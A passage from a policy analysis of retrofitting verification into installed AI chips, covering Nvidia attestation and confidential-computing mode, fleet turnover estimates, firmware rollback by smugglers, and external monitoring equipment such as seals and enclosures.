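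Sources conflict on whether Nvidia's Ampere chips have an on-chip root of trust and measured boot. Microsoft says the A100 has both, along with a unique identity set at the factory and signed attestation reports. Nvidia lists the on-chip root of trust and measured boot as new in Hopper. Microsoft worked with Nvidia on the A100's protected mode and describes its attestation in detail, so the A100 probably had some version of these functions. But the mode was only a trial, and a regulator should not assume that every A100 can produce a report that Nvidia's current service will accept.

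Hopper GPUs have a factory key and can attest in CC mode, but Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a guide to setting up the Fleet Intelligence agent, limits the integrity check to Blackwell and newer GPUs with CC mode off. Nvidia does not explain why. If Hopper lacks a circuit the check needs, it will never have the check. If Nvidia has not written the software, an update could let a large part of the installed fleet produce signed daily reports without the slowdown of CC mode.

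TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia expected to offer its location check on Blackwell first and was exploring ways to support Hopper and Ampere. Until Nvidia supports Hopper, the new requirement for neoclouds abroad will be weaker for those chips, because the agent will send readings from their servers but no signed reports that could expose a replica.

The 72-GPU Blackwell racks may also gain protection after installation, despite Grace's limits. Super Protocol's October 2026 list marks both versions, the GB200 and GB300, as "expected" to work through Confidential Bare Metal, Nvidia's new option for dedicated machines. A reply in another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, states that only the small GB10 chip lacks support, not the larger Grace-Blackwell systems. Neither page explains what would protect data in Grace's memory, which is the first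 thing a developer would need to know to keep weights from the operator.

### Turning on CC mode in an existing server

For now, CC mode is the usual way to get signed reports from a Hopper GPU. An owner who has been running H100s without it would need to do roughly the following:

1. Check the main processors. For eight-GPU Hopper servers, Nvidia lists AMD's Milan and Genoa and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. Intel's Sapphire Rapids, the generation before Emerald Rapids, is not on the list, and in 2023 Intel had enabled TDX on it only for selected customers. An owner with unsupported processors may have to replace them.
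2. Update the firmware. By August 2025 Nvidia required at least version 1.8.0 of its Hopper firmware package.
3. Turn on TDX or SEV-SNP in the server's start-up settings and reboot. Lenovo Press, in its instructions for TDX, also has the owner enable SGX, which TDX uses for remote attestation.
4. Install a suitable host operating system. In August 2025 this meant a modified version 6.12 of the Linux kernel for Intel servers, or version 6.11 for AMD.
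5. Switch the GPUs to CC mode with Nvidia's administration tool and reset them.
6. Create a confidential virtual machine, install the driver and the workload inside it, and run attestation before starting work.

The update is quick. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* allows about 85 minutes for the tray that holds the main processors, if the owner updates its components one at a time. An owner can update many servers in parallel, so even a large cluster might lose only part of a day. Moving workloads into confidential virtual machines probably takes more effort, especially for a developer that has never used virtual machines for training and would have to change how it schedules jobs and diagnoses faults.

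The owner also loses some functions. Nvidia's release notes from August 2025 list these among others:

- GPUDirect RDMA.
- MPS, which lets several programs share a GPU efficiently, although Nvidia said it might add this later.
- Registering a program's existing memory for fast transfers to the GPU.
- Sharing data directly with graphics software.
- In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, Nvidia's profiling tools and every GPU communication library except its own NCCL.

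Hopper's eight-GPU mode also works only on air-cooled servers, so an owner of liquid-cooled H100s could protect GPUs individually but could not train across them. For confidential containers, Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* adds that every GPU in a server must be in CC mode and belong to the same virtual machine, so an owner who uses containers cannot convert only part of a server.

These losses matter little to a company that runs a finished model on single servers. For a developer training across thousands of GPUs, the loss of GPUDirect RDMA could outweigh all the others. A regulator that wanted signed reports from such a cluster would do better to press Nvidia for an integrity check that works on Hopper chips outside CC mode than to require CC mode.

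### How fast the older chips become a minority

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world had AI computing power equal to more than 15 million H100s. This figure covers several manufacturers' chips and is not a count of them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the data to January 2026.

Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 5 million H100-equivalents must have been in place before that year. Blackwell sales took off only in early to mid-2025. Unless owners had already retired many chips, at least a third of the computing power installed at the end of 2025 came from chips older than Blackwell or from other manufacturers. By contrast, the B300 alone made up most of the computing power that Nvidia was selling, and the H100 had dropped below 10 per cent of Nvidia's AI revenue.

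A simple model shows how quickly the share of chips without a given feature could fall. Suppose that none of today's chips has the feature, every new chip has it, and owners retire no chips. If the fleet grows by a factor of g each year, the share without the feature after t years is 1/gᵗ. If manufacturers need d years to build the feature into their chips, the share stays at 100 per cent for d years and is then 1/gᵗ⁻ᵈ.

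| Years from now | Fleet triples yearly, feature ships now | Fleet triples yearly, feature ships in two years | Fleet doubles yearly, feature ships now | Fleet doubles yearly, feature ships in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 11% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 4% | 33% | 13% | 50% |
| 4 | 1% | 11% | 6% | 25% |

Nvidia already sells encrypted GPU links, so the columns for a feature that ships now apply to them. The other columns apply to a FlexHEG guarantee processor, which may take more than two years to ship. Factories keep producing the old design during the delay, so if the fleet triples each year, a two-year wait leaves nine times as much computing power without the feature.

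Retiring old chips would speed this up less than one might expect, because most of a fast-growing fleet is new. In a fleet that has been tripling every year, two-thirds of the computing power is less than a year old. If chips last five years, owners would retire only a ninth of today's computing power within three years and a third within four. The five-year lifespan is an assumption, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also treats the chips that OpenAI rents as staying in its fleet for several years.

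A small share can still be a lot of computing power. One per cent of the 5 million H100-equivalents installed before 2025 is 50,000, which could do 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days at full speed. Growth in the number of newer chips will solve most of the problem for cloud customers, who can choose a newer machine, but not for a treaty with a fixed limit on training, because the old chips can still do as much computation as before.

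Concentrated ownership makes retrofitting easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government could therefore reach most of the world's AI computing power by dealing with five companies, though it would need Google's and Amazon's help with the chips they design themselves. The other 29 per cent, more than 4 million H100-equivalents, belongs to many smaller owners.

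### Owners who refuse to update

Nvidia leaves firmware installation to server owners. The *Known Issues* page for its DGX B200 servers, for example, tells owners to download the firmware by hand from a support website. A smuggler can keep the old version, and the GPU will still work. The Chip Security Act would probably not change this for chips already abroad.

The machines a regulator most wants to update are therefore the least likely to get the update. Together, they could still form a useful cluster. TRT World reports that US prosecutors charged smuggling rings with trying to divert more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 H100s, enough to do 10²⁶ operations in about seven months.

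Nvidia has some indirect leverage because it could put a new check in a driver that owners need for later software. Smugglers could stay on the old driver for a long time, but they would gradually lose bug fixes and support for new software. A regulator would also need a register of exported chips to identify those that had never sent a report, so that investigators could look for them.

An owner could also install an update to pass an inspection and later roll back to the old firmware. Nvidia blocks this at least in part. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, Nvidia does not support returning to version 1.7.1 or earlier for owners who use its confidential computing modes with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later. On the DGX B200, rollback from the July 2026 firmware bundle fails for the retimers, small chips that clean up signals on the links.

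The compatibility notes leave unclear whether "not supported" means that the GPU itself blocks the older version or only that Nvidia will not help if something breaks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged the H100's protection to be probably too weak for a treaty, and nothing in the notes overturns that judgement. An owner with physical access could also replace the firmware and time a voltage glitch so that the signature check wrongly succeeds. Nvidia added defences against such faults in the Turing and Ampere generations, but it has not published how hard they are to defeat.

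A verifier who can demand a signed report depends less on rollback protection, because they can reject old firmware even if the chip accepts it. Rollback is therefore a modest problem for Blackwell, but a more serious one for an offline licence on a Hopper GPU that nobody checks remotely.

### Equipment fitted around the chips

External equipment isn't limited by the chip's own circuits, and some of it works with any manufacturer's accelerators. Petrie and Aarne think this could be especially important for countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips. But the owner has to let people in to install it, so it suits a treaty or an agreement with a cloud company better than a search for smuggled chips.

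The main options differ greatly in how much they would disrupt a working data centre:

| Equipment | Installation | Cooling and repairs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitor at the edge of the site | Route every outside link through it | Unaffected | Cannot see work inside the building |
| Current sensor | Fit a coil to each GPU's power supply | Unaffected | Needs complete declarations of permitted work |
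| Replacement network card | Shut down each server and swap the card | Little effect | Misses traffic that stays inside a server or rack |
| Replacement management module | Shut down each server and swap the module | Little effect | Sits off the main data path, so its readings are easier to fake |
| Seals and cameras | Seal server cases, racks or rooms | Cooling unaffected; some repairs break a seal | Reveals tampering only afterwards |
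| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Rebuild each server or rack inside it | Needs redesigned cooling; makes repairs very difficult | A state might still get in |

The network monitor probably needs the least installation work, because a data centre has far more servers than outside links. It would also add no heat near the GPUs. Nobody has yet built the monitor that Cankaya and colleagues designed.

Technicians can replace a server's network card because it is a separate part, and Amazon fits its own in its 72-GPU Nvidia racks. Petrie and Aarne note that modern cards such as Nvidia's ConnectX-8 already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits that handle 800 gigabits a second, so some servers might need only new firmware. However, the largest cloud companies have built their own systems for managing and encrypting network traffic, and Petrie and Aarne expect replacing these systems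 to be costly.

In a 72-GPU rack, exchanges over NVLink never reach the card, so it could monitor a smaller share of the work than in an eight-GPU server. The card could fill this gap by reading the GPU's memory, but CC mode blocks reads by outside devices. An owner would therefore have to choose between memory inspection and CC mode, unless Nvidia changed CC mode to give the card access, perhaps through TDISP.

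The management module is a small plug-in computer that technicians use to control a server remotely. Many newer servers have one that follows a common standard, so an owner can replace it without changing the motherboard. It already receives data such as power use and has little effect on the GPU's performance, which makes it easier to modify than a network card. It could be a cheap second source of evidence, but it would be weak by itself. An owner could remove a replacement card or module and put the original back, so inspectors would have to seal the server case as well.

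Enclosures are harder to add. A box around a single accelerator has to fit that model exactly, while a larger box can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack. The larger box is quicker to design, but opening it exposes more GPUs. Most existing data centres use air cooling, which requires openings in the box. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with metal-coated foam, which blocks a straight path for tools, and monitoring the foam's shape with radio waves. Researchers have tested the radio method only against metal probes.

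Some ways of disabling a chip after a break-in also suit installed hardware better than others. Capacitors need no change to the chip, but the manufacturer has to build antifuses into the silicon. Another design, which needs no battery, derives a secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure's wall, so drilling through the wall destroys the key. This protects attestation reports well, but it disables the accelerator only if the accelerator needs something that the key decrypts. If that is firmware, a single leaked decrypted copy could unlock every machine.

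Frequent repairs make seals more practical than sealed boxes. Meta's Llama 3 training run had almost nine interruptions a day on about 16,000 GPUs. Many of these did not require anyone to open a server, but if a quarter did, inspectors would have to watch and reseal about two servers every day. A site of that size would need inspectors living nearby, or cameras that both sides trusted to record each repair. Sealing a whole room would take fewer seals and let technicians work inside, but the cameras would then have to show what the technicians did to each machine.

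Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept a 1 to 2 per cent increase in the cost of a data centre, perhaps 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with strong support from leaders. For a $30,000 GPU alone, those limits are $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. The parts for the early FlexHEG proof of concept cost under $5,000 per unit. Fitting one unit to each GPU would add at most 17 per cent to the cost of the GPUs, while fitting one to each eight-GPU server would add about 2 per cent. These figures exclude installation, lost computing time, inspectors' salaries and the cost of making the prototype secure.
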